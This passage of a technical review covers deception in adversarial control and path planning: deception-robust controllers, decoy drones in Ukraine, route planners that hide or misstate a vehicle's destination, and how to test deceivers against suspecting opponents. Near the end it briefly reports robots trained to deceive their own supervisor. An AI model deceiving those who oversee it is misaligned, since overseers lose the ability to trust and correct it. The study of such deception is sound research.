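The tank game lasts for several time steps, so McEneaney and Singh compute a value function backwards from the final costs. They write it as V(x, q), where x is the true state and q is Blue's belief, which determines what Blue will do. At every time t before the end, the calculation has three parts:

M_t(x, q, u) = max over w of Σ_j P_xj(u, w) V_(t+1)(j, q′)

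L_t(q, u) = Σ_x q(x) M_t(x, q, u)

u* = the action u with the lowest value of max over q of [I_t(q) + L_t(q, u)]

Here u and w are Blue's and Red's actions, P_xj is the probability that the game moves from state x to state j, and q′ is Blue's belief one step later. In the first line, Red knows the true state and takes the action that maximises Blue's cost. Blue does not know the true state, so the second line averages these costs over the belief. Blue also does not know which belief is correct, because that depends on what Red has been doing, so in the third line Blue chooses the action that does best under the least favourable belief. The table for the two-road example shows a small case of this last calculation.

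The value function optimistically assumes that Blue will know the correct belief from then on, and pessimistically assumes that Red will know both the true state and Blue's belief. McEneaney explains that he could have assumed that Red knows only the true state, but that the stronger assumption gives better guarantees.

The calculation also projects the belief forward as if no new observations will arrive, although new reports do update the information state when they come in. The controller therefore assigns no value to sending a Blue aircraft somewhere just to get a better look, which could be a serious omission in a game about uncertain sightings.

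### The saddle-point assumption

The method comes with a guarantee. If the controller's choice is strictly the best by the third line, then for any other choice there is some belief and some plan of Red's that would cost Blue more than the worst case it had accepted. The proof depends on a condition that McEneaney and Singh call the saddle-point assumption:

max over q of min over u of [I(q) + L(q, u)] = min over u of max over q of [I(q) + L(q, u)]

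On the left-hand side, Blue learns the correct belief before choosing an action, while on the right-hand side it must choose without knowing which belief is correct. The assumption is that not knowing does not raise Blue's worst case.

This holds in the two-road example. If Blue knew the correct belief was 0.8, it would guard the right road and face a loss of 3.6. If it knew the correct belief was 0.5, it would guard the left road and face a loss of 4.5. The larger loss, 4.5, is also the worst case Blue accepts when it does not know which belief is correct.

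But a small change can make it fail. Suppose Blue loses 10 points for guarding the wrong road and none for guarding the correct one, and Red can always make the sensor name the road it isn't attacking. After a report of "right", the correct probability of an attack on the right is 0.8 if Red never deceives and 0.44 if Red deceives only when it attacks on the left. If Red deceives whenever it attacks on the right, the probability is 0, because the sensor then reports every attack on the right as "left".

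If Blue knew which of these beliefs was correct, it would never expect to lose more than 4.4 points. Without that knowledge, its worst-case loss is 8 points if it guards the left and 10 if it guards the right. Under the rule, Blue therefore guards the left, the opposite of what the sensor reported, and Red can exploit this by being honest. Blue would do better to toss a coin, since it would then lose 5 points on average whatever Red does.

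McEneaney and Singh admit that the assumption is hard to verify for a given problem, but argue that without it the theory "cannot be translated into a useful result". In his other paper, McEneaney gives a similar warning about the certainty equivalence principle, which justifies combining the information state with the value function in this way. Mathematicians have proved that principle for only a limited class of problems.

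### How fast the calculation grows

In general, an information state assigns a number to each of infinitely many beliefs, so no computer could store it. McEneaney showed that the computation becomes finite if Blue's losses occur only at the end of the game and its starting information has a simple form. In the simplest case, the computer only has to store a list of points.

The list can still become very long. In the worst case, its length grows in proportion to (#W)^t, where #W is the number of actions Red can take and t is the number of time steps. In the two-road example, Red has two options before each report, so two reports allow four sequences. These give beliefs of 0.94, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, and the computer can merge the two that are equal. If Red had four options at each step, ten steps would allow more than a million sequences, and there is no reason to expect many of them to give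 equal beliefs.

Blue can compute the value function before the battle, but it has to update the information state as reports arrive during the battle. McEneaney and Singh therefore say that pruning the list is critical. They add that, with fixed computing power, it isn't obvious whether the deception-robust or the risk-averse controller will do better, and they suggest that larger problems may require the risk-averse one.

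Pruning might also give the enemy a new way to deceive Blue. Hespanha points out in *Application and Value of Deception* that a player can exploit a rival's limited computation as well as its limited information. If the rival examines only some of the possible continuations, a diversion can draw its search away from the one that matters. An enemy who knew how Blue pruned its list of beliefs could look for a deception that depended on the discarded ones.

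Ariyur, Lawson and colleagues, including Singh, later proposed using the approach outside air warfare, to direct the sensors and defences of a computer network (*Deception Robust Control for automated cyber defense resource allocation*, 2011). They argue that the theory applies to any game of this type in which one side has less information. Mareddy and Maity study deception and counter-deception with reinforcement learning, in which programs improve their strategies by trial and error (*Learning Deceptive Strategies in Adversarial Settings*, 2025).

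### The comparison

McEneaney and Singh tried values of κ from 0 to 10 and simulated 8,000 games for each point on their graph. Blue's average cost fell as κ rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.6, then rose and levelled off above the naive controller's cost, because at very large values of κ Blue always prepared for the worst possible arrangement of tanks and ignored its sensors. The deception-robust controller's average cost was lower than the risk-averse controller's at any κ.

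The paper calls the naive approach "highly suboptimal" but does not give a figure for the improvement. Its graph has an axis from 5 to 20 points, and it includes no table of costs. An average of 10 points would mean that Red captured the site in between 30% and 48% of games, depending on how many tanks survived, so differences of a few points would matter a great deal to Blue.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain differences of that size. Blue loses between 0 and 24 points in each game, so an average over 8,000 games should rarely be off by more than about 0.3 points. The best value of κ is less certain, since small errors can shift the lowest point of a bumpy curve. McEneaney and Singh also stress that the best value will differ from one problem to another.

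The comparison gives the risk-averse controller one advantage, because McEneaney and Singh found the best κ by running the same game in which they compared the controllers. A designer would have to choose κ before meeting the enemy, and a bad choice could leave Blue worse off than with the naive controller. The deception-robust controller has no such parameter to tune, but it needs an accurate list of what Red can do.

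The experiments did not include a controller that used the ordinary belief but minimised the average cost, instead of acting on one selected state. In the two-road example, that controller would avoid the naive controller's mistake at a belief of 0.6, but decoys would still fool it at 0.8. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the deception-robust controller's advantage comes from resisting deception and how much from handling ordinary uncertainty better. Games against an honest Red would also have been useful for measuring how much Blue's caution worsens its results when there is no deception.

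The results also depend on how well Red deceives, and McEneaney and Singh do not explain in the 2007 paper how Red chose its decoys and stealth. In his doctoral dissertation, *Deception in two-player zero-sum stochastic games*, Singh derived an automatic controller that plans Red's deceptions, assuming it can model Blue's algorithm completely. Such a controller would severely test any fixed Blue controller, although few real enemies would know so much about Blue's algorithm.

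Singh also used an example game to show that Red, which sees everything, should play differently when its opponent does not. Hiding tanks on one road and showing decoys on the other would be pointless against an opponent who saw everything, but it helps against one who has to rely on sensors. For future work, he proposed studying mixed strategies, in which Red would choose among its deceptions at random.

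### When a manipulated sensor is still useful

In the two-road example with strong decoys, the deception-robust controller guards the left road regardless of the sensor reading, so the sensor is of no use to Blue. Hespanha worked out when this happens in a small game where the attacker is the one being deceived.

The attacker strikes one of two targets, and the defender divides three defensive units between them. The attacker loses nothing if it strikes an undefended target, and loses c₁, c₂ or 1 if one, two or three units defend it. The defender can also reveal one of its units to the attacker. To deceive the attacker, the defender hides two units at one target and reveals the third at the other, so the weaker target looks stronger.

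If the defender completely controls what the attacker sees, the attacker can do no better than toss a coin, and its expected loss is the same as if it had no sensor.

The sensor can be useful if it sometimes detects hidden units too. Hespanha calls a sensor trustworthy if it is at least as likely to detect two hidden units as one displayed unit. An attacker with a trustworthy sensor should strike the target where the sensor detected nothing, or toss a coin if the reports for both targets are the same. This holds even when the defender's best strategy is to deceive every time. Suppose that c₁ is 0.4 and c₂ is 0.8, and the sensor detects two hidden units 90% of the time and one displayed unit 30% of the time. The attacker's expected loss is then 0.48, compared with 0.6 without a sensor.

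With an untrustworthy sensor, the outcome depends on how much protection the defender loses by using deception. If c₁ + c₂ is at least 1, the defender can make the sensor worthless again. If the sum is less than 1, two units protect a target poorly, so the defender would prefer to keep all three together, but this deception requires splitting them up. Suppose that c₁ is 0.2, c₂ is 0.5, and the sensor detects three hidden units 60% of the time, two hidden units 40% of the time and one displayed unit 70% of the time. By Hespanha's formulas, the attacker can reduce its expected loss from 0.5 without a sensor to 0.37 by following the sensor about 43% of the time and ignoring it otherwise.

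These results help interpret McEneaney and Singh's graph. At very large values of κ, their risk-averse controller ignored its observations and did worse than the naive controller, which treated them as accurate. Red's decoys probably did not make Blue's sensors worthless, and preparing for the worst case every time may partly explain the risk-averse controller's worse performance.

### Decoy drones in the war in Ukraine

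The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counted 5,131 drones in Russia's attacks on Ukraine in December 2025, of which 38% were decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) put the share at 30–40% in May 2026. According to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month*, the common Gerbera decoy costs $2,000 to $3,000, a Shahed attack drone costs $50,000 to $70,000, and Ukrainian air defences cannot tell them apart. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025) describes wooden decoys with devices that make them look like large transport planes on radar. Defenders may fire 30 to 40 shells at a single drone, at about $9,000 each. McEneaney and Singh's scoring would leave out this expense, because it counts only surviving tanks and the loss of the site.

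A decoy drone is a false signal, and the people who launch it are the deceivers. Singh's automatic controller for Red was meant to work out what the defenders believe and choose when to mislead them, but a decoy drone does neither. Aircraft used as decoys can also have other roles. Adevărul's *O nouă provocare pentru apărarea antiaeriană ucraineană* (2026) reports that Gerberas also carry explosives and gather intelligence, and that one had been adapted to carry a small attack drone. Defenders therefore cannot safely ignore a drone even when they correctly identify it as a Gerbera.

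## Planning a route that hides or misstates its destination

A vehicle may be able to mislead an opponent through its choice of route alone. In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) imagine a convoy taking an important person to one of five places. An observer who wants to send an assassin to the right place sees every move the convoy makes, but has to infer the destination from the route.

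### Inferring a destination from a route

To plan a misleading route, the deceiver needs an observer model, which is an assumption about how a watcher infers a goal from movement. In most of these models, the observer expects travellers to prefer short routes. For each possible goal, the observer adds the distance the vehicle has already covered to the shortest remaining distance, then subtracts the shortest distance from the start to that goal. The result is the extra distance the vehicle will have travelled if it is going there. The observer treats goals with a smaller extra distance as more probable.

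A simple way to turn this into probabilities is to give each goal a weight of e^(−extra distance) and divide each weight by their sum. Suppose a vehicle starts at (0,0) on a grid of city streets. Its true goal is at (4,6), and the only other possible goal is at (−4,6). Both are 10 blocks away.

| Vehicle's position | Blocks covered | Extra distance to true goal | Extra distance to false goal | Belief in true goal |
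|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,6) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| (1,6) | 7 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| (−1,6) | 7 | 2 | 0 | 12% |

If the vehicle drives straight up to (0,6), the observer's belief stays at 50:50 the whole way. This adds no distance, because the vehicle has to go up six blocks in any case. It can then turn right and arrive after 10 blocks. Of the 210 shortest routes to the true goal, this is the only one that keeps the observer at 50:50 for six blocks. If the vehicle instead starts by moving one block to the right, the observer's belief in the true goal immediately rises to 88%.

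The vehicle can also drive past the turning to (−1,6). The observer's belief in the true goal falls to e^(−2) / (e^(−2) + 1), or about 12%, but the vehicle has to come back, so the trip is 12 blocks instead of 10.

Masters and Sardina call these two kinds of deception dissimulation, or "hiding the real", and simulation, or "showing the false". At (0,6) the observer does not know where to send the assassin, though it may guess correctly. At (−1,6) it would send the assassin to the wrong place. Masters and Sardina count both positions as deceptive, because they call a step truthful only if the true goal is more probable than every other goal. (0,6) is a doubtful case under Bond and Robinson's definition, because a vehicle on a shortest route to its goal has arguably sent no false signal. A squirrel robot that merely stayed away from its stores would not have sent one either.

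The timing of a detour matters as much as its length. If the vehicle goes one block left at the start, then six blocks up and five to the right, it also covers 12 blocks, but the belief in the true goal is 12% all the way up instead of only at one corner.

### The last deceptive point

Whatever route the vehicle takes, its destination eventually becomes obvious. Masters and Sardina define the last deceptive point as the position after which every remaining step is truthful. In the grid, this point is (0,6) for the 10-block route and both 12-block routes, since all three pass through that corner on the way to the goal. The detours make the observer more confident in the wrong goal, but they do not bring the vehicle closer to the true goal before the deception ends.

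Masters and Sardina measure how far a deception reaches by how much closer the vehicle is to its goal at the last deceptive point than at the start. This is the shortest distance from the start to the goal minus the shortest distance from that point to the goal, which gives 10 − 4 = 6 blocks in the grid. Counting steps would be misleading, because a vehicle could prolong the deception by circling a false goal without getting any closer to the real one.

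They also derived a formula for the distance from the true goal within which no step can be deceptive:

(c + a − b) / 2

Here a is the shortest distance from the start to the true goal, b from the start to the false goal, and c between the two goals. In the grid this is (8 + 10 − 10) / 2 = 4 blocks, so no deceptive position can be closer to the true goal than (0,6). If there are several false goals, the limit is the lowest of their results.

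The result depends heavily on the map. If the false goal were at (4,10), directly beyond the true one, the distance would be (4 + 10 − 14) / 2 = 0. Every shortest route to the true goal would also be the beginning of a shortest route to the false one, and the observer would consider both goals equally likely until the vehicle stopped. With the original map, the observer is 88% confident in the true goal when the vehicle still has three blocks to go. An opponent that can reach the goal in the time the vehicle takes to drive those three blocks can still intercept the vehicle, even if its earlier guesses were wrong.

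### Four strategies on game maps

Masters and Sardina tested four ways of planning a deceptive route on 50 problems set on maps from video games. They added three candidate goals at random locations to each problem. The simplest strategy goes to a false goal first and then to the true one. The other three head for a target point, which is the deceptive point closest to the true goal on a shortest path between the true goal and a false one. One of them takes the shortest route to the target, one favours moves towards the false goal where there is a choice, and one excludes every truthful position from its search.

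The table gives the average route length and the share of routes that were still deceptive halfway to the distance at which all routes become truthful.

| Strategy | Average length | Increase over shortest route | Deceptive at halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to true goal | 215.9 | – | 40% |
| Through the false goal | 375.2 | 74% | 100% |
| Through the target point | 245.2 | 14% | 76% |
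| Through the target, leaning towards the false goal | 245.6 | 14% | 72% |
| Through the target, excluding truthful positions | 248.7 | 15% | 100% |

Excluding truthful positions kept every route deceptive and added only 15% to the distance, whereas going through the false goal added 74%. Leaning towards the false goal brought no clear improvement over driving straight to the target. The program took about 700 times as long to exclude truthful positions as to plan a plain route through the target, because it recalculated the probabilities at each position. Masters and Sardina point out that it could calculate them once in advance for the whole map.

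The two scores of 100% are little evidence of how well the routes would deceive real observers, because Masters and Sardina scored the routes with the same kind of observer model that they had used to plan them. In this model, the observer's belief about the destination depends only on the start and the vehicle's current position. If the vehicle in the grid returns from (−1,6) to (0,6), the belief goes back to 50:50, although a person would probably notice the U-turn. Masters and Sardina concede that a person who sees a vehicle reach the false goal and keep going will know immediately that it was not the destination.

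People seem to find such tricks natural. Masters and Sardina cite a 2006 study in which Jian and colleagues asked people to draw a route as if they were being watched, without giving away where they were going. The drawings contained 38 recognisable strategies, including heading straight for a decoy. Masters and Sardina also cite a 2005 experiment on hiding the real route, in which Root and colleagues planned drone reconnaissance flights ahead of a ground journey. The drones flew over every road that could carry military traffic, not just the one the ground vehicles would use, so an enemy watching the flights could not tell from them which road to defend.

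### Planning around what the adversary believes

Masters and Sardina's planner is designed to keep as much of the route deceptive as possible, whether or not the deception is useful at each point. Ornik and Topcu instead value deception only for its effect on the vehicle's reward. They write the reward as L(s, B, a), where s is the vehicle's position, B is the adversary's belief and a is the vehicle's action. For example, robbers who reach a bank gain points if the police expect them at another bank and lose points if the police have guessed correctly.

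The planner treats each combination of the vehicle's position and the adversary's belief as one state. An action moves the vehicle and may also change what the adversary believes. The planner looks for the policy that maximises the expected total of L(s, B, a) over time. This is an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve, if the adversary updates its belief using only its current belief and the vehicle's latest move, and the deceiver knows both the belief and the update rule.

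A real deceiver would seldom know so much about its adversary. Ornik and Topcu consider three gaps in its knowledge:

- **The current belief.** The deceiver knows where it is but cannot see what the adversary thinks, so the process becomes partially observed. The deceiver keeps its own probabilities for the adversary's possible beliefs, updates them after each move, and maximises its average reward.
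- **The update rule.** The deceiver knows only a range of possible rules, which makes the process an uncertain Markov decision process. It chooses the policy that does best under the worst rule in the range.
- **The reward.** The deceiver does not know exactly what it will gain or lose, so it plans with the lowest reward it thinks possible in each state.

### Robbers and camouflage

In Ornik and Topcu's main simulation, robbers move around a grid with three banks, one of which is their true goal. For each step they spend there, they gain 10 points if the cops suspect another bank and lose 10 if the cops suspect the right one. The cops suspect one bank at a time. After each move, they keep their guess with probability 0.9 and otherwise switch to a bank that the robbers have just moved towards or are standing in.

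Robbers who drive directly to their bank and stay there have about ten steps before the cops guess correctly, and then lose 10 points at every step. The best policy is to stay until the cops guess correctly, head towards another bank until the cops change their guess, and then return. This policy earned an average of about 3.9 points per step over 2,000 steps, so the robbers must have spent at least 39% of the time in the bank undetected.

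The robbers lost little by not knowing how quickly the cops changed their minds. Their average fell only to about 3.5 when they planned for any probability between 0.05 and 0.2, and it was also about 3.5 when they did not know how much a successful robbery would earn. Ornik and Topcu explain that the robbers should follow the same general plan in all these cases. The robbers did worse when they could not see the cops' current guess, because they use that guess to decide when to leave.

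Barring the robbers from one of the two false banks made no noticeable difference, since they could pretend to be going to the other, but barring them from both reduced their reward considerably. Similarly, a vehicle that must keep to certain roads could lose much of its ability to deceive.

In the camouflage example, the adversary knows the goal but may not know where the vehicle is. The vehicle earns up to 10 points per step, depending on how close it is to the goal, but earns nothing while the adversary's estimate of its position is within one square of the truth. Using camouflage deducts 5 points per step and fails to hide the vehicle 10% of the time. The best policy is to approach under camouflage and stay until the adversary finds out where the vehicle is. The vehicle then drives away without camouflage so that the adversary tracks it, and turns back under camouflage. The adversary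 sees the retreat accurately but is misled afterward because it continues to believe the last thing it saw.

Ornik and Topcu admit that both adversaries are very easy opponents. Neither adversary has any memory, so the same trick works every time. The cops never move, and robbers who have lost points because the cops guessed correctly can leave the bank and start again, which is probably unrealistic.

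### Allowing for inefficient travellers

A watcher rarely has just one guess, and real travellers do not always take the shortest route. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2022), in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, allow for both with the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the most random behaviour that fits what the observer knows. For each goal, their observer expects the traveller to reach that goal with the highest possible probability while minimising the expected total of

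c(s, a) − αH(π(s))

over the journey. Here c is the cost of a move, usually its distance, and H is the entropy of the traveller's choice of move, which is high when the choice is very random. The number α sets how much inefficiency the observer expects. Savas and colleagues also discount later moves slightly to keep the total finite.

If moves always succeed, the probability of a route falls exponentially with its cost divided by α. In the grid example, a rough version of this observer therefore divides the extra distance by α. When the vehicle is at (−1,6), this observer gives the true goal a probability of 12% if α is 1, 38% if α is 4 and about 48% if α is 20. An observer who expects wandering learns almost nothing from a wrong turn, so the deceiver gains little by making one. In an example where each move had a cost of 10, Savas and colleagues found that their planner made larger detours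 as α rose from 1 to 6, but took the shortest route when α reached 20.

### The linear program

Savas and colleagues then give each position a deception cost. To suggest a false goal, which they call exaggeration, they use

f(s) = 1 + Pr(true goal) − Pr(most probable false goal).

This cost is 0 when the observer is sure of a false goal, 1 when the true goal ties with the leading false one, and 2 when the observer is sure of the true goal. They call hiding the goal ambiguity. For ambiguity, the cost is instead the sum of the differences between the goals' probabilities, which is 0 when all the goals are equally likely.

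They find the best policy by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the quantity to minimise and all the constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are x(s, a), the expected number of times the vehicle takes action a at position s. The program minimises

Σ g(s, a) x(s, a)

under two constraints:

1. Σ_a x(s, a) − Σ_s′,a P(s′, a, s) x(s′, a) = 1 at the start and 0 at every other position along the way. The vehicle must leave each position as often as it enters it, apart from the extra departure at the start.
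2. Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) = R_max, where r(s, a) is the chance that an action leads directly to the true goal, and R_max is the highest achievable probability of getting there. Deception must not make the vehicle less likely to arrive.

The cost g is f multiplied by a discount for positions further from the start. A strong discount makes distant detours cheaper and so produces longer ones. Without a discount, g is equal to f. The simple observer from the grid example then gives these totals:

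| Route | Blocks | Total deception cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up, then right | 10 | 12.7 |
| Up, one block left, then back to the right | 12 | 14.0 |
| One block left, up, then right | 12 | 9.4 |

A detour at the top is worse than no detour. It adds a position where the observer believes in the false goal, at a cost of 0.24, but it also takes the vehicle through (0,6) twice, at a cost of 1 each time. The early detour puts the vehicle in seven positions that cost 0.24 each. Of these three routes, the program would choose the early detour.

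Positions where the observer is certain of a false goal add nothing to the deception cost, so the vehicle could wander among them indefinitely. To prevent this, Savas and colleagues solve a second linear program, which finds the policy with the fewest steps among those with the same deception cost. They divide x(s, a) by its total over all actions at position s to get the probability that the vehicle takes action a there.

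The same method can handle deadlines. Savas and colleagues planned routes through Manhattan using travel times based on Uber speed data, and required at least an 80% chance of arriving on time. The planner chose a shortest route, with no deception, when the vehicle had 30 minutes, but sent it toward the false goal first when it had 40.

### Testing the routes on people

Unlike the designers of the other planners, Savas and colleagues showed their routes to people. In two online studies, each participant saw a single route segment on a map (the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the route), guessed the route's goal and rated their confidence.

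The first study had 320 participants and used a map with two goals and some obstacles. It compared four routes: the linear program's, Masters and Sardina's route through a false goal, the shortest route, and one from a 2015 method by Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa. Their method improves the shortest route by small adjustments, so it can miss a better route that looks very different. People guessed wrong about ten times as often with the linear program's route as with the shortest one, and about twice as often as with Dragan and colleagues' route. The linear program's route and Masters and Sardina's both did significantly better than the other two (p < 0.001), and Savas and colleagues report no significant difference between the top two.

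The statistics printed for this study do not match its design. The degrees of freedom in an F-test depend on the number of groups and participants. With four methods, four lengths and 320 people, the test for the effect of the method should have 3 and 304. The paper gives 2 and 228, which would be right for the second study's three methods and 240 people, so the figures may have been copied from that study.

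The second study used a map with four goals and did not test the shortest route as a separate condition. The linear program's route misled people significantly more than Masters and Sardina's did (p < 0.001). But Masters and Sardina's strategy used the decoy nearest the true goal, and on this map that produced the shortest route, so the linear program was compared with a route that made no detour. Savas and colleagues also tested only the simplest of Masters and Sardina's strategies, not the one that excludes truthful positions.

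The linear program had no significant advantage over Dragan and colleagues' method in how often people's first guess was wrong or how confident they were. But when participants also named the second most likely goal, they were more likely to miss the true goal with both guesses under the linear program (p < 0.001). This could matter against an opponent with enough guards for two places. An opponent with guards for only one would act on its first guess, for which the study found no clear benefit.

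### Misleading a neural network

An opponent might use a neural network to predict a vehicle's destination. *Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues, 2022) presents Adversarial RRT*, a planner designed to mislead a network that estimates the probability of each possible goal from observations of the vehicle.

RRT* is a standard planner that builds a tree of possible paths from the vehicle's starting position. It picks random points on the map, connects each one to the tree by the cheapest path that avoids obstacles, and reroutes existing branches when a new point offers a shortcut. It normally measures cost by length. Nichols and colleagues replace the length of a path with

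∫ (1 − αD) ds,

which adds up a cost for each short stretch ds. D is the predicted deception on that stretch, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much deception counts. (It has nothing to do with the α in Savas and colleagues' model.) If α is 0, the planner minimises length as usual. If α is 1, a perfectly deceptive stretch costs nothing.

They tried two versions of D. One, for hiding the goal, is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all the goals seem equally likely. The other, for suggesting a false goal, is the probability of the leading false goal minus that of the true goal.

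The planner predicts D with its own neural network, which stands in for the opponent's. The network's prediction at any point depends on the whole path up to that point, so when the planner reroutes a branch, it has to recalculate the cost of everything further along. This dependence also removes RRT*'s usual guarantee of approaching the best path as the tree grows.

Nichols and colleagues trained the planner's network and the observer's network separately, each on 40,000 near-optimal paths to five goals on a fixed map. The simulated vehicle moved forward at 1 metre per second and had a minimum turning radius of 1 metre. They measured the observer's cumulative accuracy, the share of the journey during which its top guess is correct, and averaged it over 1,500 paths on three maps.

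The observer network identified the vehicle's goal 46% of the time on near-optimal paths. When the planner chose paths that suggested false goals, accuracy fell to 10%, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among the five goals. These paths were at most 16% longer than optimal. Hiding the goal reduced accuracy to about 17%, close to random guessing, as expected if the paths gave little information about the destination. An ordinary random planner also reduced the network's accuracy, but its paths were 40% longer than optimal.

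In a longer test, a simulated pirate as fast as the vehicle started near the middle of the five goals and headed for whichever one the observer thought most likely. The vehicle reached its goal first in 52.8% of runs with ordinary RRT*, 75.4% when it suggested false goals and 74% when it hid the true one. With 500 runs for each method, the improvement over RRT* is much too large to be chance, but the difference between suggesting and hiding could be. Suggesting a false goal misled the network more but gave no clear advantage in the race, possibly because the pirate could correct its course every second.

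The results were weaker on a 10-kilometre map with a vehicle that moved like a delivery drone, at 90 metres per second and with a minimum turning radius of 300 metres. Suggesting false goals lowered the observer's accuracy from 47% to 19%, about the level of guessing, and made the paths 29% longer. Hiding the goal lowered accuracy to 27% and made the paths 22% longer.

The choice of observer also favoured the planner. Their networks had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of paths, so the planner could probably predict the observer's mistakes better than those of an unfamiliar system. The observer had also never seen a deceptive path, and *Leveraging Adversarial Machine Learning Techniques for Deceptive Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Nichols, 2022) leaves open whether the method would work on an observer that expects deception.

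### Newer planners

Savas and colleagues' linear program plans the entire journey in advance, so it has to start again if a road closes or the true goal changes. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* avoids this by looking only a few steps ahead. At each stage, the planner lists the short paths the vehicle could take and gives each a score C, where lower is better. It then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(−λC), so paths with lower scores are more likely. A high λ makes the vehicle nearly always choose the path with the lowest score, while a low λ makes it less predictable. The vehicle follows the chosen path for one or more steps, and then the planner repeats the process.

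In the exaggeration tests, each step towards the false goal lowered the cost at first, but later only steps towards the true goal did. The designer could make this switch sudden or gradual. With low randomness and suitable settings, the routes closely matched a route that Savas and colleagues' linear program had produced for the same map.

With four possible moves at each step, looking three steps ahead gives only 64 candidate paths, but coordinating three vehicles may require the planner to compare 64³, or 262,144, combinations. In these tests, the planner scored routes using only distances to the goals, on the assumption that an observer expects a shortest path. It did not estimate what the observer believes. In one test with an obstacle, all 500 simulated routes pointed closer to the false goal than to the true one on average. This confirms that the vehicle exaggerated as intended, but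 the test did not measure how many observers the routes would fool, because no observer took part.

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, consider an observer that can obstruct the vehicle as well as watch it. Their planner picks routes that give the observer little useful information for deciding where to intervene. Information is useful here only if it improves that decision. For example, if an observer with one roadblock would put it in the same place whether it thought the true goal was 20% or 40% likely, the vehicle has no reason to avoid a movement that raises the observer's estimate from 20% to 40%. In simulated grids, the method did better than earlier deceptive planners and than cautious planning without deception.

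A vehicle may also have several observers. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) deals with observers who have mixed motives and a limited view, so a robot's movements may need to be clear to some of them but not to others. It also describes switching, a third style of deceptive motion besides exaggeration and ambiguity. At each step, the robot picks a goal at random, sometimes the true one, and moves toward it.

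A vehicle's movements can reveal more than a single destination. Someone who watches a person's autonomous car every day could work out when that person is away from home and whom they visit. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses this more general problem, in which an adversary tries to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour. The system chooses its actions so that the adversary draws the wrong conclusion about the system's goal.

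Most of these planners assume an unsuspecting observer. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, however, the observer learns from one journey to the next, and in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Ralston and colleagues, 2025), the opponent actively counters the misdirection.

Tests on physical vehicles are rare. Masters and Sardina, Ornik and Topcu, and Nichols and colleagues all worked in simulation, and Savas and colleagues showed people routes on a screen. These simulations leave out driving errors, which caused all five failures of Wagner and Arkin's physical hiding robot. *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* (2025) reports tests with a boat on a lake and a small quadrotor in a laboratory, but those robots deceived their own supervisor, not an opponent.

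## When the opponent expects to be deceived

Nearly all the deceivers described so far faced opponents that did not suspect them. The pilferer robot took every long stop as a sign of food. Nichols and colleagues call their observer a naive adversary, "unaware that any deceptive actions are being taken against it". A high success rate against such an opponent may mean the deception is good or only that the opponent is weak.

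### The weak-mark problem

Wagner and Arkin raise this problem. In hide-and-seek, the result depends on the seeker's programming as well as the hider's algorithm, so a hider may succeed only because the seeker is what they call a "weak mark". They also did not compare their algorithm with a control algorithm because, without established measures of success in the field, even a statistically significant advantage might only have shown that the control was weak.

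An opponent that is easy to fool inflates every deceiver's score, whether or not there is a control. This is a separate problem from a weak control, which exaggerates the difference between two deceivers. Wagner and Arkin describe their eight types of seeker as having different strategies for choosing actions, but the types differed only in their sensors. The hider planned as if any seeker that detected a clue would believe it, and the study did not include a seeker that detected the clues and discounted them.

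An experimenter can check a mark's competence by testing it against an honest opponent. Nichols and colleagues' observer did much better than guessing on ordinary paths, so it could interpret honest movement. However, this test does not measure resistance to deception. A mark that interprets honest evidence well may be easier to fool because it relies more on such evidence. In Wagner and Arkin's game, for example, the seeker with no sensors was the hardest to deceive.

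### What a sound test needs

A better test would use several kinds of opponent: one that guesses, one that trusts what it sees, one that knows the deceiver's rule and one that learns from experience. Testing against the trusting opponent would show the deceiver's best case, and testing against the one that knows the rule would show how much protection remains when the rule is no longer secret.

The test also needs a condition in which the deceiver withholds information without falsifying it, like the silent robot that the squirrel experiments lacked.

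Suttle and colleagues come close to this in their work on observers that can obstruct a vehicle by placing one obstacle at any of several marked points. They compared their deceptive planner with older deceptive planners and with a cautious planner that always prepares for the worst obstacle, whatever the observer believes. The comparison with the cautious planner tests whether deception works better than caution alone.

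They also measured how much deception lengthened the trip, by dividing the trip's total length by the length of the shortest route. The total includes detours the vehicle made to mislead the observer and any extra distance the obstacle added. A ratio of 1 would mean that the vehicle traveled no extra distance.

The results depended heavily on when the observer acted, so an average over all possible moments would have hidden most of the differences between the planners. On one map, the new planner did best if the obstacle appeared during the first five steps. On another, the important period was steps 19 to 30, although one of the older planners overtook the new one after step 26. During these periods, a small movement could greatly change the observer's belief, and the obstacle could add a lot to the trip. Outside them, the results were mixed, and on the first map the older planners did better.

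Suttle and colleagues' observer can act, but it still assumes the vehicle is heading for its goal fairly efficiently. A fuller test would also let the two sides meet repeatedly, so that the observer could notice that the assumption was wrong.

### Six stores and a rival that knows the rule

The success of a deception can depend heavily on whether the rival suspects it. Suppose a robot has three full stores and three empty ones, and visits only the empty ones while a rival is watching. The rival knows that three of the six are full but not which, and it can raid one before help arrives.

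A rival that trusts the visits goes to a site it has seen the robot visit and finds nothing. A rival that knows the robot visits only empty sites rules that site out. Three of the remaining five are full, so its chance of picking a full one rises from 1/2 to 3/5. After seeing the robot visit three different sites, it has ruled out every empty one and is certain to pick a full one.

| Different empty sites visited | Trusting rival's chance of finding food | Chance for a rival that knows the rule |
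|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

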